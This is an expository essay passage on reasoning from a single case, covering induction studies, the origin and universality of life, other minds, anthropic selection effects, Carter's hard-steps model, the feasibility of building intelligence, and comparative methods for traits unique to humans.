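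For floridium's conductivity, the most common estimate was 100%, whether the students had read about one sample, three or twenty. Further samples made little difference because one had already convinced them. For obesity, the estimates rose with the number of men, but students who had read about twenty obese men still generalised less strongly than students who had read about a single sample of floridium. Averaging Nisbett and colleagues' figures over the three sample sizes shows that the students expected about 94% of floridium to conduct and about 58% of the tribe's men to be obese.

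The students' explanations fit these numbers. On conductivity, 31 of the 46 wrote that samples of an element are alike in such properties, and on obesity, 31 wrote that people differ. The five who thought that the men of a tribe would resemble each other in weight estimated on average that 79% were obese, compared with 53% among those who thought that weights would vary. Ten students objected that a sample was too small, nine of them in response to the questions about the bird or the men's weight.

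The students reasoned roughly as Norton's theory describes, but their beliefs about variety could still be wrong, and another experiment suggests how. Nisbett and colleagues describe a study in which George Quattrone and Edward Jones showed students at Princeton and Rutgers a video of a man making a choice, such as whether to listen to rock or classical music. The students then predicted what a hundred others at the man's university had chosen. They generalised more boldly from his choice when they thought he attended the other university. Quattrone and Jones's explanation is that people know how varied their own group is but are free to imagine that strangers are all alike. When Nisbett and colleagues repeated the study at Michigan, they found a difference of similar size, but with fewer participants it was only marginally significant.

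If that explanation is right, a class can look uniform because we know very little about it. Anyone thinking about intelligent beings other than humans therefore risks assuming they are more alike than they are, since nobody has met any.

### Is all life on Earth one example?

Biologists also have a sample of one, because all known life, from bacteria to whales, descends from a last universal common ancestor. In *Challenges for a Universal Theory of Life* (2019), the philosopher Carol Cleland concludes that known life amounts to a single example, and that one cannot safely generalise from it to life everywhere. Her first reason is that a single example is logically too few. Her second is that life elsewhere might have a different chemistry. Biochemists have found that life could differ from the familiar kind in significant ways at the molecular level, and astrobiologists have explored how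 metabolism and reproduction might work with elements other than carbon.

The philosopher Carlos Mariscal reports an analogy of Cleland's in his chapter of Dick's collection *The Impact of Discovering Life Beyond Earth* (2015). A scientist has to work out what all mammals have in common but can study only zebras. She might decide that mammals have hooves and stripes. She might also dismiss mammary glands, which give mammals their name, because only half of her zebras have them.

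Mariscal thinks that some generalisations survive this. He compares two claims about life on Earth.

In the genetic code, 64 three-letter sequences of DNA or RNA specify 20 amino acids. With minor exceptions, every organism uses the same code. According to the standard explanation, from Francis Crick, an early ancestor came to use this code, and any later change would have put the wrong amino acids into thousands of working proteins, often fatally. Some biologists argue that the code is also better than 99.97% of the alternatives at limiting the damage from errors, but thousands of other codes would still have done as well. With a different start, life on Earth might have used one of those, so we have no reason to expect this code elsewhere.

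The second claim is that hereditary information is digital, meaning it consists of discrete units that an organism can copy exactly. Mariscal argues for this without mentioning Earth. If you photocopy a poem, then photocopy the copy, and keep going, specks accumulate until nobody can read it. Hereditary information copied this way would degrade over generations. If life anywhere must pass on information faithfully and indefinitely, it needs some kind of code that it can copy without loss.

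Mariscal's rule is to ask what justifies a biological generalisation. If the justification depends on an accident of Earth's history, the generalisation applies only to Earth. If it depends only on mathematics, physics, chemistry and the principles of evolution, we can expect the generalisation to hold wherever life evolves. For example, we can expect a limit on the size of a simple cell, because a cell's volume grows faster than its surface area. We can also expect fewer large predators than organisms at the bottom of the food chain, because energy is lost at each step. Mariscal is not surprised that zebras reveal so little about mammals as a group, because mammals are a product of one particular history. He replies that a scientist who studied zebras could still learn how animals adapt to eating grass, and could expect similar creatures under similar pressures to adapt in corresponding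 ways.

Cleland and Mariscal disagree less than they appear to. Cleland's point of logic is too strong, because Mill's chemist also has a single example and generalises from it safely. Her chemical point is much better. It is a background fact, in Norton's sense, and it counts against generalising because it gives us reason to think that living things could vary in their chemistry. In Mariscal's successful cases, a theory supports the conclusion and life on Earth illustrates it. For example, someone who had never heard of DNA could follow the argument about photocopies. So Mariscal is not really generalising from life on Earth.

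It is still disputed whether the theories apply to everything that should count as life. Mariscal assumes that living things evolve and face the problem of faithful inheritance, while Cleland suspects that even Darwinian evolution may not be essential to life. In *The Problem with Agnostic Biosignatures* (2022), Cleland advises scientists to look for anomalies that might turn out to be biological, and warns that people tend to force new things into old categories. For example, astronomers recorded Uranus as a star before William Herschel noticed that it moved and was shaped like a disc, and he then mistook it for a comet. Biologists who believed that all viruses were tiny mistook the first giant viruses for bacteria, which delayed their discovery by ten years.

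Because all organisms on Earth share an ancestor, they count as only one example of life in the universe. But their common ancestry also makes each of them good evidence about the rest of life on Earth, including species not yet discovered. A biologist who finds a new beetle in a rainforest can be confident about its genetic code before testing it, because the beetle inherited the code from the same ancestor as every other beetle.

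### Other minds

The same fact helps with one of the oldest arguments from a single case. When I burn my hand and wince, I feel pain. I see other people wince but never feel their pain, so I seem to have only my own case to go on when I conclude that they feel pain too. Mill defended this inference in a later book. Critics have complained ever since that it is a weak induction from one instance to billions, and Ludwig Wittgenstein asked how anyone could generalise from the one case so irresponsibly.

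In *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds* (2000), the philosopher Elliott Sober used likelihoods to answer this question. Suppose that another person winces. One hypothesis is that pain produces the wincing, as it does in me. Another is that a different process produces it without pain. If both hypotheses predict the wincing equally well, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the person's behaviour cannot decide between them. My own case can decide between them only if I would be more likely to feel pain if the other person does than if they do not. Sober pointed out that our common ancestry provides this connection, which the complaint about small samples assumes is absent.

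A small model shows how this works. Suppose that the other person and I descend from an ancestor who winced, and let *a* be the probability that this ancestor felt pain. Each of us feels pain with probability *h* if the ancestor did and with a lower probability *l* if the ancestor did not. Once we fix the ancestor's state, what happens along one line of descent is independent of the other. The probability that we both feel pain then exceeds what it would be if we were unrelated by

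$$a(1-a)(h-l)^2$$

This is above zero whenever the ancestor's state is uncertain and makes some difference to the descendants. With *a* = 0.5, *h* = 0.9 and *l* = 0.1, the probability that I feel pain is 0.82 if the other person does and 0.18 if they do not. My one case therefore favours the hypothesis that they feel pain by about 4.6 to 1. If inheritance is more faithful, with *h* = 0.99 and *l* = 0.01, the ratio rises to about 50 to 1. For a distant relative, whose line of descent has had longer to change, *h* and *l* might be 0.6 and 0.4, and the ratio falls to about 1.08 to 1. A Martian shares no ancestor with me, so this argument gives a ratio of exactly 1 to 1.

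Sober's answer does not prove that other people have minds, because a sceptic can start from a very low prior. The sceptic can also ask how I know that pain runs in families when I have only felt my own. I can reply that nervous systems are hereditary and that my pain depends on my nerves, but I learned the second fact partly from my own case, so the regress problem for Norton's theory also arises here. Still, the original complaint that one case is too few fails, because one case can be enough when the person generalising knows of a connection between it and the others.

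### A question to ask

When someone draws a general conclusion about a class from a single case, we can ask what known fact gives us reason to think that members of the class resemble each other in the relevant respect.

A traveller arrives in a remote village and meets one resident, a dentist who speaks Portuguese. The traveller can reasonably conclude that most of the village speaks Portuguese, because people who live together need a common language, but not that most of the village are dentists. Both conclusions would rest on a single resident, but the traveller already knows that people in a village tend to share a language and have different occupations.

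For the gorilla argument, the class is beings more intelligent than everything around them, and the respect is how they treat the others. Common ancestry might give us reason to expect similar behaviour from a close relative of humans, but not from a machine. Extending the human case to machines requires another fact. It might come from a pattern across many species that differ in intelligence, or from a theory of what any capable agent has reason to do, much as Mariscal's claim about heredity came from a theory of copying.

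## What changes when the single case is ourselves?

If intelligence had never evolved on Earth, nobody on Earth would be studying its origin or noticing its absence. Philosophers call this an observer selection effect. It does not arise for a chemist testing a sample of bismuth, who would exist even if the sample had never formed.

Two imaginary universes each have a million planets like Earth. In the Easy universe, intelligent life evolves on half of them. In the Hard universe, it evolves on exactly one.

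If an outsider sent a probe to a planet picked at random, the probability of finding intelligent life there would be 0.5 in the Easy universe and one in a million in the Hard universe. A discovery would therefore favour Easy by 500,000 to 1.

Now suppose there is no outsider, and the inhabitants of each planet look for intelligent life on their own planet. All 500,000 populations in the Easy universe find it, and so does the one population in the Hard universe. Whoever looks is certain to succeed in either universe, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The two universes differ in how many planets are empty, but those planets have no inhabitants to report on them.

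The Hard universe has an inhabited planet only because the example stipulates one. If each planet had an independent chance *x* of producing observers, a universe might contain nobody at all. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, take this into account. The probability that at least one of *N* planets produces observers is

$$1-(1-x)^N$$

With a million planets, this is about 63% if *x* is one in a million and about 0.1% if *x* is one in a billion. Our existence is therefore good evidence against values of *x* far below 1/*N*, but it hardly helps us tell one in ten thousand from one half. The universe may well contain far more than a million suitable planets, in which case our existence is compatible with much smaller values of *x* without being a surprise.

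### Do more observers make a hypothesis more likely?

Some philosophers reject the ratio of 1 because the Easy universe has 500,000 times as many inhabited planets, so any given person had many more chances to exist in it. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, introduce the dispute with a story. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails. Each person wakes up alone in a numbered room, knowing all this, and has to judge how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

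According to the *self-sampling assumption*, each observer should reason as if they were a random pick from all the observers in their reference class. Before the people in the story see their room numbers, they should consider heads and tails equally likely. Someone who then sees a number of ten or lower should favour heads by 100 to 1, because everyone has such a number if the coin landed heads and only 1% do if it landed tails.

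Under the *self-indication assumption*, people should also treat their own existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. On this view, the people in the story should start by favouring tails by 100 to 1. A low room number then brings them back to even odds.

If the reference class is intelligent beings, self-sampling leaves the likelihood ratio between the two universes at 1. Assuming each inhabited planet has the same population, self-indication favours Easy by 500,000 to 1, as if we had sent the probe.

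Critics complain that self-indication lets people learn too much about the universe without observing it. In Shulman and Bostrom's own example, intelligence evolves either on most planets with life or on only one in 10<sup>1000</sup>. Even if all the other evidence favoured the second hypothesis by a trillion trillion to one, someone who accepted self-indication should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it was false. Brewer and colleagues find the same problem in a related rule that the statistician Radford Neal proposed in 2006. Imagine a woman who has spent her life in a cell, and whose prior for the fraction of suitable planets where life starts is spread evenly over many orders of magnitude. Applying the rule to her own existence would make her 99.9% sure that the fraction is more than one in a thousand.

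Self-sampling has awkward consequences too. One is the Doomsday argument, which treats a person's place in the order of human births as a random draw from all the humans who will ever live. Roughly 50 billion people have been born so far, and a place that early is a thousand times more probable if there will be 100 billion people in total than if there will be 100 trillion, so we should expect humanity to end sooner than we otherwise would. Many people find this hard to believe, and philosophers have repeatedly arrived at self-indication as a way to avoid it, since self-indication makes larger populations more probable by exactly the factor that the Doomsday argument makes them less probable. Self-sampling also depends on the choice of reference class. If the class in the coin story includes only people who have found a low number on their door, the number is no evidence about the coin.

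Brewer and colleagues propose a rule that multiplies two probabilities. The first is the probability that a particular person exists, with all of her memories. If there are *M* observers and each has a tiny chance ε of being exactly her, this is about ε*M*. The second is the probability of selecting her from those observers, which is 1/*M*. The product is ε whatever *M* is, so the rule doesn't favour large populations as long as somebody exists. They also argue that the choice of reference class doesn't affect the conclusions if the class is large enough for the question, though they leave a formal theory of this to later work.

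This rule gives a sensible result for the woman in the cell. But it keeps the Doomsday argument, which Brewer and colleagues accept as a correct and rather mild inference, so it is unlikely to persuade people who adopted self-indication to escape that argument. There is no agreed answer, so the claim that our existence is no evidence that intelligence arises easily depends on rejecting self-indication.

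### Does life's early start show that life is easy?

We were bound to find that life began on our planet, but perhaps not that it began so early. Life appeared on Earth within a few hundred million years, which seems surprising if it usually takes far longer to start than a planet has. Many scientists have therefore concluded that life starts easily wherever conditions resemble those of the young Earth.

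A selection effect weakens this argument as well. Evolution took nearly four billion years to get from the first cells to people who study the origin of life. If it always takes about that long, life must have started early on any planet of Earth's age that has such people, no matter how rarely life starts.

Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, worked out how much evidence is left. They assumed that life starts at a constant average rate λ once a planet becomes habitable. Let *a* be the time from then to the earliest evidence of life, and *b* the time to the last moment at which life could start and still produce observers by now. The probability that life started as early as it did, given that it started in time for us, is

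$$\frac{1-e^{-\lambda a}}{1-e^{-\lambda b}}$$

If λ is very large, this is close to 1. If λ is very small, it is close to *a*/*b*, because a single rare event is equally likely to happen at any point in the available time. The early start can therefore favour fast life over slow life by a factor of at most about *b*/*a*.

In Spiegel and Turner's optimistic case, life appeared within 0.2 billion years and had 3 billion years available, a ratio of 15. In their conservative cases, life appeared after 0.8 billion years and had only 0.9 billion available, a ratio of 1.1. The ratio would have been 300 if life had appeared within ten million years, but nobody has direct evidence that it did.

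Spiegel and Turner then tried three priors for λ. Someone who first treated all rates up to a very high maximum as equally probable would still think, after seeing the evidence, that life starts quickly, while someone who treated all average waiting times up to a trillion years as equally probable would still think it starts slowly. The evidence made a noticeable difference only with a prior spread evenly over orders of magnitude, and even then there was a 12% chance that life starts less than once per billion years on average. They concluded that the early start is some evidence that life is common, but is consistent with life being arbitrarily rare. A second, independent origin of life would be much stronger evidence.

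### Kipping's odds

Spiegel and Turner had to assume how long evolution needs to produce observers. Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, treated the rate at which observers evolve as unknown and inferred it together with the rate at which life begins. In his model, life has to begin and then evolve into beings who can date early fossils and forecast their planet's future climate, all while Earth is habitable. He put that window at 5.3 billion years, from the oldest evidence of liquid water 4.4 billion years ago to the expected death of plants about 0.9 billion years from now.

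Kipping calculated the smallest likelihood ratio between life starting quickly and life starting slowly that any rate for the evolution of intelligence would allow. He did not choose a prior for the two hypotheses. The ratio depends on the age of the earliest evidence of life. In 2024, Moody and colleagues dated the last universal common ancestor to 4.2 billion years ago, and Kipping used that date to update the calculation in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (2025).

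| Earliest evidence of life | Age in billions of years | Minimum odds for fast life |
|---|---|---|
| Microfossils in Western Australia | 3.465 | 2.8 to 1 |
| Fossil mounds in Greenland | 3.7 | 3.8 to 1 |
| Carbon in ancient crystals (disputed) | 4.1 | 8.7 to 1 |
| Last universal common ancestor | 4.2 | 13 to 1 |

The last figure comes from the formula *T*/(2*t*), where *T* is the length of the window and *t* is the time from its start to the first evidence of life. With the 2024 date, *t* is 3.8% of the window. If life and intelligence are both slow, then on the few planets where both arise, life will have started that early about 7.7% of the time. This is about twice 3.8% because an early start leaves more time for intelligence. If life is fast, it starts that early almost every time, which is 1/0.077, or about 13, times as often.

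By convention, statisticians call odds above 10 to 1 strong evidence. Kipping found that his odds stay above 11 to 1 however much longer Earth remains habitable, but drop to 9 to 1 if life began on Mars and travelled here. He warns that further study may overturn the 2024 date, and that conditions like Earth's may be very rare even if life starts easily in them.

Kipping concluded that if we could rerun Earth's history, life would probably start again in most runs but intelligence might not. The odds that intelligence is rare are only 3 to 2, though, which hardly favours either view, and his 2025 paper does not revise them.

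Kipping's 13 is slightly lower than the 15 in Spiegel and Turner's optimistic case, which they regarded as borderline. Kipping removed much of the guesswork about evolution, but someone who starts by thinking that fast life is a thousand times less probable than slow life will still think it about 77 times less probable after seeing his evidence. Brewer and colleagues show that Kipping's approach is compatible with Brewer's earlier analysis, *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth* (2008), because the two differ only in which facts they count as new evidence and which they put into the prior. They conclude that life could still be rare on either approach.

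Older fossils probably wouldn't settle the matter. Although *T*/(2*t*) grows without limit as *t* shrinks, the formula compares slow life with life that starts almost at once, and real chemistry presumably takes some time. Chen and Kipping (2018), in *On the Rate of Abiogenesis from a Bayesian Informatics Perspective*, found that an earlier date adds very little once *t* is much shorter than the waiting time at the fastest rate anyone considers possible.

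### Carter's hard steps

The date of our arrival may be evidence too. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans had appeared about halfway through the Sun's life of roughly ten billion years. He saw no reason why the time evolution needs to produce observers should be related to the lifetime of a star. If evolution typically needed much less time, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger Earth. If it needed about the same time, that would be a coincidence. Carter preferred the remaining possibility, that it typically needs far longer than any star lasts. On that view, observers never appear on almost all planets, and on the few where they do, they appear fairly late in the time available.

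He explained this by supposing that evolution had to pass through one or more hard steps, each with an average waiting time much longer than the habitable window. If there are *n* such steps, the chance of completing them all by time *t* grows as *t*<sup>*n*</sup>. *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2019) writes this chance as $(t/\tau)^n$, where τ is the typical time for a step, and assumes four steps. If τ were 100 billion years and a planet had 5 billion, the chance would be about one in 160,000.

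The lucky planets have a curious pattern in common. A very hard step is about equally likely to happen in any million years of the window. So on planets where all *n* steps happened in time, their dates are scattered like *n* points dropped at random on a line of length *T*. On average, those points divide the line into *n* + 1 equal parts, and the expected spacing is

$$\frac{T}{n+1}$$

The expected time left after the last step is also one part. Carter thought the window was ten billion years long and about half over, which suggests two parts and one hard step. Later researchers estimated that plants will die out in one to two billion years. If the window is 5.6 billion years long and one billion years remain, there are between five and six parts, so about five steps.

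Researchers' most popular candidates also number five: the origin of life, photosynthesis that produces oxygen, cells with a nucleus, multicellular animals, and humans. According to *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, by the geobiologist Daniel Mills and colleagues, these events are about 0.84 billion years apart on average. The formula predicts 0.93 billion years.

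The agreement is good, but the expected spacing doesn't depend on how hard the steps are. A step that typically takes 100 billion years and one that typically takes 100 trillion leave the same average gap on the planets where both succeed. So even if the pattern showed that intelligence is improbable, we couldn't tell from it whether intelligence evolves on one planet in a thousand or one in 10<sup>1000</sup>.

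Hard steps would also weaken Kipping's result, because his model treats evolution from the first cells to humans as one process with a constant rate. If that evolution consisted of four hard steps, an early start for life would be less surprising, even if the origin of life were also a hard step, because the later steps need so much time. The odds then become *T*/(5*t*), or about 5 to 1 instead of 13 to 1.

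### Did the environment set the timetable?

Mills and colleagues reject the assumption that life and the planet evolve on independent timescales. Carter had found it hard to think of any reason why our arrival should have been delayed. They suggest it was delayed because humans could not have breathed for most of Earth's history. The atmosphere had practically no oxygen until about 2.2 to 2.4 billion years ago, and oxygen did not settle near its present level until about 400 million years ago. People need more than half the present level to live somewhere permanently, and open fires need nearly 90% of it. On these figures, Earth has been suitable for humans for only the last 9% or so of its history.

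In this alternative, each major step could happen once the environment allowed it, and perhaps needed no great luck. Humans came late because the conditions they needed developed late. Living things produced most of the oxygen, and models suggest that once photosynthesis had evolved, oxygen may have been bound to build up eventually.

The usual reason for thinking the steps improbable is that each seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues reply that earlier or parallel cases may have died out without leaving a trace. The first organisms to take a step may also have prevented others from repeating it. The first microbes to release oxygen, for example, could have outcompeted any later ones before these had perfected the chemistry. (Whether human-like intelligence evolved more than once is a separate dispute.)

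Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted Carter. If the rise of oxygen itself needed great luck, there would still be a hard step, but a geological one. Observing other planets could help distinguish the two models. Oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on sufficiently old Earth-like planets if there are no hard steps, and rare if photosynthesis or the rise of oxygen is a hard step. Astronomers could observe either result, whereas we could not have observed our own failure to evolve.

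### Is intelligence hard to build?

The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers have argued that because blind evolution produced human intelligence, engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it in machines, and before very long. Selection effects do not weaken this argument as proof that natural processes can produce intelligence.

The claim about engineers also assumes that intelligence was not extremely hard for evolution to find, as Shulman and Bostrom point out. They contrast a world in which small improvements lead smoothly from simple nervous systems to human brains with one in which evolution needs extraordinary luck. Every civilisation in either world will find that evolution produced its ancestors, so under self-sampling a civilisation cannot tell from this fact alone which world it lives in. Self-indication strongly favours the first world, though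 it is compatible with intelligence being moderately rare.

Moravec compared AI to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible before people managed it. But flight evolved several times, and our existence does not seem to require it, so people could have wondered about flight on a planet where nothing flew. The evolution of flight is therefore much better evidence that flight is easy than our own evolution is that intelligence is easy. Shulman and Bostrom make the same point with echolocation. Suppose echolocation occurs either on all planets with observers like us or on 1% of them. Finding it on Earth favours the first hypothesis by 100 to 1, even under the self-sampling assumption.

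Animals outside our own line of descent provide evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve, because our existence did not require them to become intelligent. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses, crows and elephants have since evolved complex learning, memory and tool use separately from us. This counts against the idea that those abilities are very hard to evolve from such a worm. In a set of slides, Shulman lists three remaining possibilities: human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily, the step to it from the level of a crow or chimpanzee may be hard, or the worm's nervous system may have been an unusually lucky design. All these animals inherited that design, so comparing them cannot test the last possibility.

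Even if intelligence evolved without special luck, copying evolution could take a huge amount of computing power. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of nervous system evolution within one year would take between 10<sup>31</sup> and 10<sup>44</sup> calculations per second. The fastest supercomputer of the time performed about 10<sup>16</sup>. Engineers could skip much of the work, since many evolved traits, such as resistance to parasites, have little to do with intelligence, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether this would reduce the computation by a factor of 10<sup>5</sup> or 10<sup>25</sup>. And if intelligence evolves on only one in a vast number of planets, engineers who copied evolution might have to simulate many of those planets as well.

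Shulman and Bostrom conclude that human evolution should still make people somewhat more confident that human-level AI is feasible, because the evolutionary record rules out many of the ways intelligence could have been hard to evolve. How much more confident depends partly on how capable one thinks engineers are. Someone who believes engineers can solve even problems that evolution fails to solve on almost every planet doesn't need the argument from evolution.

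## Can we find the cause of a trait that only one species has?

Biologists look for the cause of a trait by comparing the separate times it evolved. If it evolved many times and the suspected cause was present each time, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

*Correlation with a limited set of behavioral niches explains the convergence*, for example, tests whether the body shapes of mygalomorphs, the spider group that includes tarantulas and trapdoor spiders, go with five kinds of behaviour. The researchers began with pairs of species, chosen so that the differences within each pair had evolved separately from those in every other pair. If a body feature and a behaviour are unrelated, then in a pair that differs in both, the spider with the behaviour is as likely to lack the feature as to have it. The chance that the two go together in every pair would be 1 in 32 for five pairs and about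 1 in 1,000 for ten.

With one pair, the chance is 1 in 2. A trait that evolved once gives us only one such pair, the lineage that has it and the nearest relative that doesn't. Counting more species with the trait doesn't help if they all inherited it from the same ancestor.

### One event, thousands of species

All mammals make milk and have a particular set of bones in the middle ear, and no other animals have either. Each trait evolved only once, so their occurring together in about 7,000 species is no reason to think they are linked. Darwin warned against this kind of inference, so the biologists Wayne Maddison and Richard FitzJohn used the name "Darwin's scenario" for cases in which two traits appear together once and pass to the same descendants.

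In 2015 Maddison and FitzJohn showed that standard statistical tests find a significant correlation in such cases anyway. Boyko and Beaulieu (2022), in *Reducing the Biases in False Correlations Between Discrete Characters*, repeated the demonstration with 100 generated family trees of 100 species each. In each tree they gave two traits to every member of one group of 40 to 60 species, and to no others. They then compared a model in which the traits evolve independently with one in which each trait can affect the other. The correlated model received 92.5% of the statistical weight on average, and the independent model was not favored in any tree.

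Uyeda, Zenil-Ferguson and Pennell (2018), in *Rethinking phylogenetic comparative methods*, worked out why. Suppose that each trait arose once, at a random point on the family tree, and that no descendant lost it. Let *T* be the total length of all the branches, and *t* the length of the branch on which both traits arose. If the traits are unrelated, the probability that both land on that branch is $(t/T)^2$. If one always brings the other with it, the probability is $t/T$. The likelihood ratio in favour of a link is therefore

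$$\frac{t/T}{(t/T)^2} = \frac{T}{t}$$

But *T* grows whenever a researcher adds species that have neither trait. Language and the control of fire, for example, both arose on the human branch, which is about 6 million years long. The branches of the great ape family tree total perhaps 45 million years, which gives a ratio of 7.5. If adding the monkeys, lemurs and other primates brings the total to 3 billion years, the ratio rises to 500. Under the most widely used test, which Mark Pagel published in 1994, a correlation is significant once the ratio passes about 115. The link between language and fire would thus be insignificant among great apes but significant among primates, even though the added species provide no information about language or fire.

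Uyeda and colleagues still give the ratio some weight. If someone picked two traits blindly and both turned out to have arisen on the same short branch, that would be a remarkable coincidence. But they agree with Maddison and FitzJohn that researchers rarely pick traits blindly, because the traits that define a group attract attention. People study language and fire together because both set humans apart. Anyone who considers only traits unique to humans will find them all on the human branch, whether or not they are linked, so the likelihood ratio goes back to 1.

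Boyko and Beaulieu think better models can fix the false correlations. The older models assume that a trait evolves at the same rate across the whole tree unless the other trait changes that rate. When Boyko and Beaulieu allowed rates to vary for unrelated reasons, support for a correlation dropped drastically. They also tried removing combinations of traits that no known species has, such as milk without the ear bones. In Darwin's scenario, this makes the independent and correlated models identical, so they can't be compared. Getting no answer is better than getting a wrong one, but it still doesn't show whether the traits are linked.

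Uyeda and colleagues say that a researcher who asks whether milk and middle ear bones are correlated should also specify which organisms the question covers. The two always occur together in known animals, which is obvious without statistics. But mammals are a very poor sample of all the animals that *might* evolve one or the other.

### Thirty-one explanations

Humans have large brains, language, an unusual degree of cooperation, fire and cumulative culture. If one or more of these traits gave humans control over other species, there are 31 possible explanations, and the human case fits them all equally well.

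A comparison case can rule out some of these combinations. Dolphins have large brains and cooperate, yet they do not control other species. In *Paleontological Tests* the astrophysicist Charles Lineweaver points out that dolphins finished evolving their large brains about 20 million years ago and have not built a radio telescope since. Dolphins therefore count against large brains alone, cooperation alone, and the two together, which leaves 28 combinations.

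However, dolphins count against these only if nothing else held them back. Lineweaver adds that an animal that has no hands and lives under water may be unable to build a telescope, or have no interest in one, however large its brain is. Adding hands and life on land to the list of possible causes gives 127 combinations, and dolphins still rule out only three.

One comparison species in the right place can help separate possible causes. Uyeda and colleagues reanalysed data on 22 lizard species that other researchers had used to argue that lizards' muscles evolve to suit the way they escape from predators. Much of the evidence came from horned lizards, which differ from other lizards in so many ways that almost any of those differences might explain their muscles. But the data included one other species in the same escape category, *Holbrookia maculata*, whose muscles were less extreme. This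 comparison allowed Uyeda and colleagues to conclude that escape behaviour explains part of the pattern and that something else about horned lizards probably explains the rest. For humans, the equivalent would be a species with language and cumulative culture but a small brain, or one with a large brain but neither language nor cumulative culture.

### Is the trait really unique?

Mussini observes in *Children of time* (2023) that people who estimate the number of civilisations elsewhere often treat human-like intelligence as a one-off unlikely to happen again.

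Whether only one species has a trait depends partly on how the trait is defined. The astronomer Carl Sagan was looking for "functionally equivalent humans", meaning any creatures able to build and operate radio telescopes. Lineweaver objects that Sagan expected many aliens to meet this definition, even though only one of the roughly 100 million species that have ever lived on Earth does. Lineweaver reports that most biologists regard a general group with one member as a contradiction in terms.

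This seems too strong. Insects were the only flying animals for about 100 million years, until pterosaurs, and later birds and bats, evolved flight. "Animals that fly" was a valid category even when it included only insects, but a biologist living then could not have worked out from insects alone how often flight evolves. Similarly, Sagan could not work out from humans alone how often species that build radio telescopes evolve.

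Sagan and Frank Drake pointed to fossils that seem to show animals' brains growing steadily larger relative to their bodies. Lineweaver replies that we would find such a trend for any trait if we started with the species that has the most of it and traced its ancestors back. Elephants' noses grew longer over time, but we don't conclude from this that evolution favours long noses. Relative brain size stayed about the same in most groups outside the line that led to humans.

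The continents provide a better test. The supercontinent Pangaea began to break up about 180 million years ago. The Conversation's *What biological clocks and geological rocks tell us about life in space* describes each isolated continent as an independent experiment in vertebrate evolution, lasting many millions of years. Lineweaver argues that if human-like intelligence were so useful, creatures on several continents should have evolved it independently, but they have not.

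Suppose, for illustration, that five landmasses were each isolated for 60 million years, which makes 300 million years of separate evolution. If human-like intelligence took 10 million years on average to appear on a landmass, and was equally likely to appear at any time, the chance that it would appear on none of them before humans came along is $e^{-30}$, or less than one in a trillion. If it took 300 million years on average, the chance is 37%. So the test counts heavily against the idea that such intelligence soon appears wherever there are land vertebrates. But we cannot use it to tell whether the average wait is 300 million years or 300 billion, because anyone can run the test only if such intelligence has appeared at least once.

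The fact that only one continent produced a species like ours adds nothing to this. Humans spread from Africa to nearly all the other large landmasses within roughly the last 100,000 years, which ended the chance for a similar species to evolve there independently. Whichever continent produced such a species first, its members would probably have found no equals on the others.

### Parts that recur and relatives that vanished

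Many components of human intelligence have evolved more than once. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) quotes the neuroscientist Onur Güntürkün, who says that a bird with a 10-gram brain can do pretty much what a chimpanzee does with 400 grams. Researchers have long debated whether birds and mammals inherited the complex circuits that support cognition from their last common ancestor, a lizard-like creature that lived 320 million years ago, or evolved them separately.

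Lineweaver doubts that such cases are truly independent. Dolphins and humans, for example, enlarged the same kind of brain with the same inherited genes, so he thinks their similarity does not tell us what to expect from aliens, who share none of that history. This is a fair point about aliens, but two lineages that enlarged their brains separately still give us two data points about which traits go together in animals that already have heads and nerves.

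Human-like intelligence as a whole may also have evolved more than once, with the other instances now lost. *Historical contingency and the purported uniqueness of evolutionary innovations* (Vermeij, 2006) compares 23 innovations that biologists had thought unique, such as feathers and the genetic code, with 55 that had evolved repeatedly. According to Live Science, Vermeij found that most of the unique ones are more than half a billion years old, while many of the repeated ones are much younger. One explanation is that old innovations look unique because the other examples have been lost. Vermeij also found that, among groups with a fossil record that had independently evolved the same innovation fairly recently, between half and three quarters contained five species or fewer. Groups that small can easily die out and leave no trace.

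This works better for the genetic code than for humans. Human language is the exception among Vermeij's unique innovations because it is recent, so its evidence has had little time to disappear. (Vermeij thinks language is such a good idea that it would evolve again, according to UC Davis' *Life, the Remake*.) Mills and colleagues' *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* suggests that geologists might be unable to recognise an industrial civilisation from hundreds of millions of years ago. If so, the fossil record can hardly support the idea that one existed either.

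Mills and colleagues think that human-like intelligence may have evolved several times among hominins, the species on the human side of the split from chimpanzees, and that our species may then have taken over the niche and driven the others to extinction. Neanderthals are the obvious candidates, although researchers still debate whether modern humans caused their extinction. Even if we did, Neanderthals are a second case only for traits they evolved separately from us.

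### Getting more evidence from one case

One way to get around a sample of one is to split the trait into parts that other animals share. Until the 1960s, people thought only humans made tools. Then Jane Goodall found wild chimpanzees making them, and other researchers found several more species that did. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission in birds, non-human primates* (Lefebvre, 2013) reviews studies of how often different kinds of animal invent new behaviours, use tools and learn from each other in the wild. In both birds and primates, the groups that do these things more often tend to have larger versions of certain brain regions, and they differ in how well they colonise new places. The evidence linking the size of these brain regions to innovation therefore does not come only from humans.

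Studying the components of human intelligence in other species may not explain how the whole arose. The biologist Anna Dornhaus notes that problem-solving, tool use and learning are common on Earth but that human-like intelligence is unique. Perhaps humans simply have more of what crows have, in which case the trend among birds and primates should extend to humans. Or perhaps the components have a new effect in combination, which studies of animals with only some of them would not reveal.

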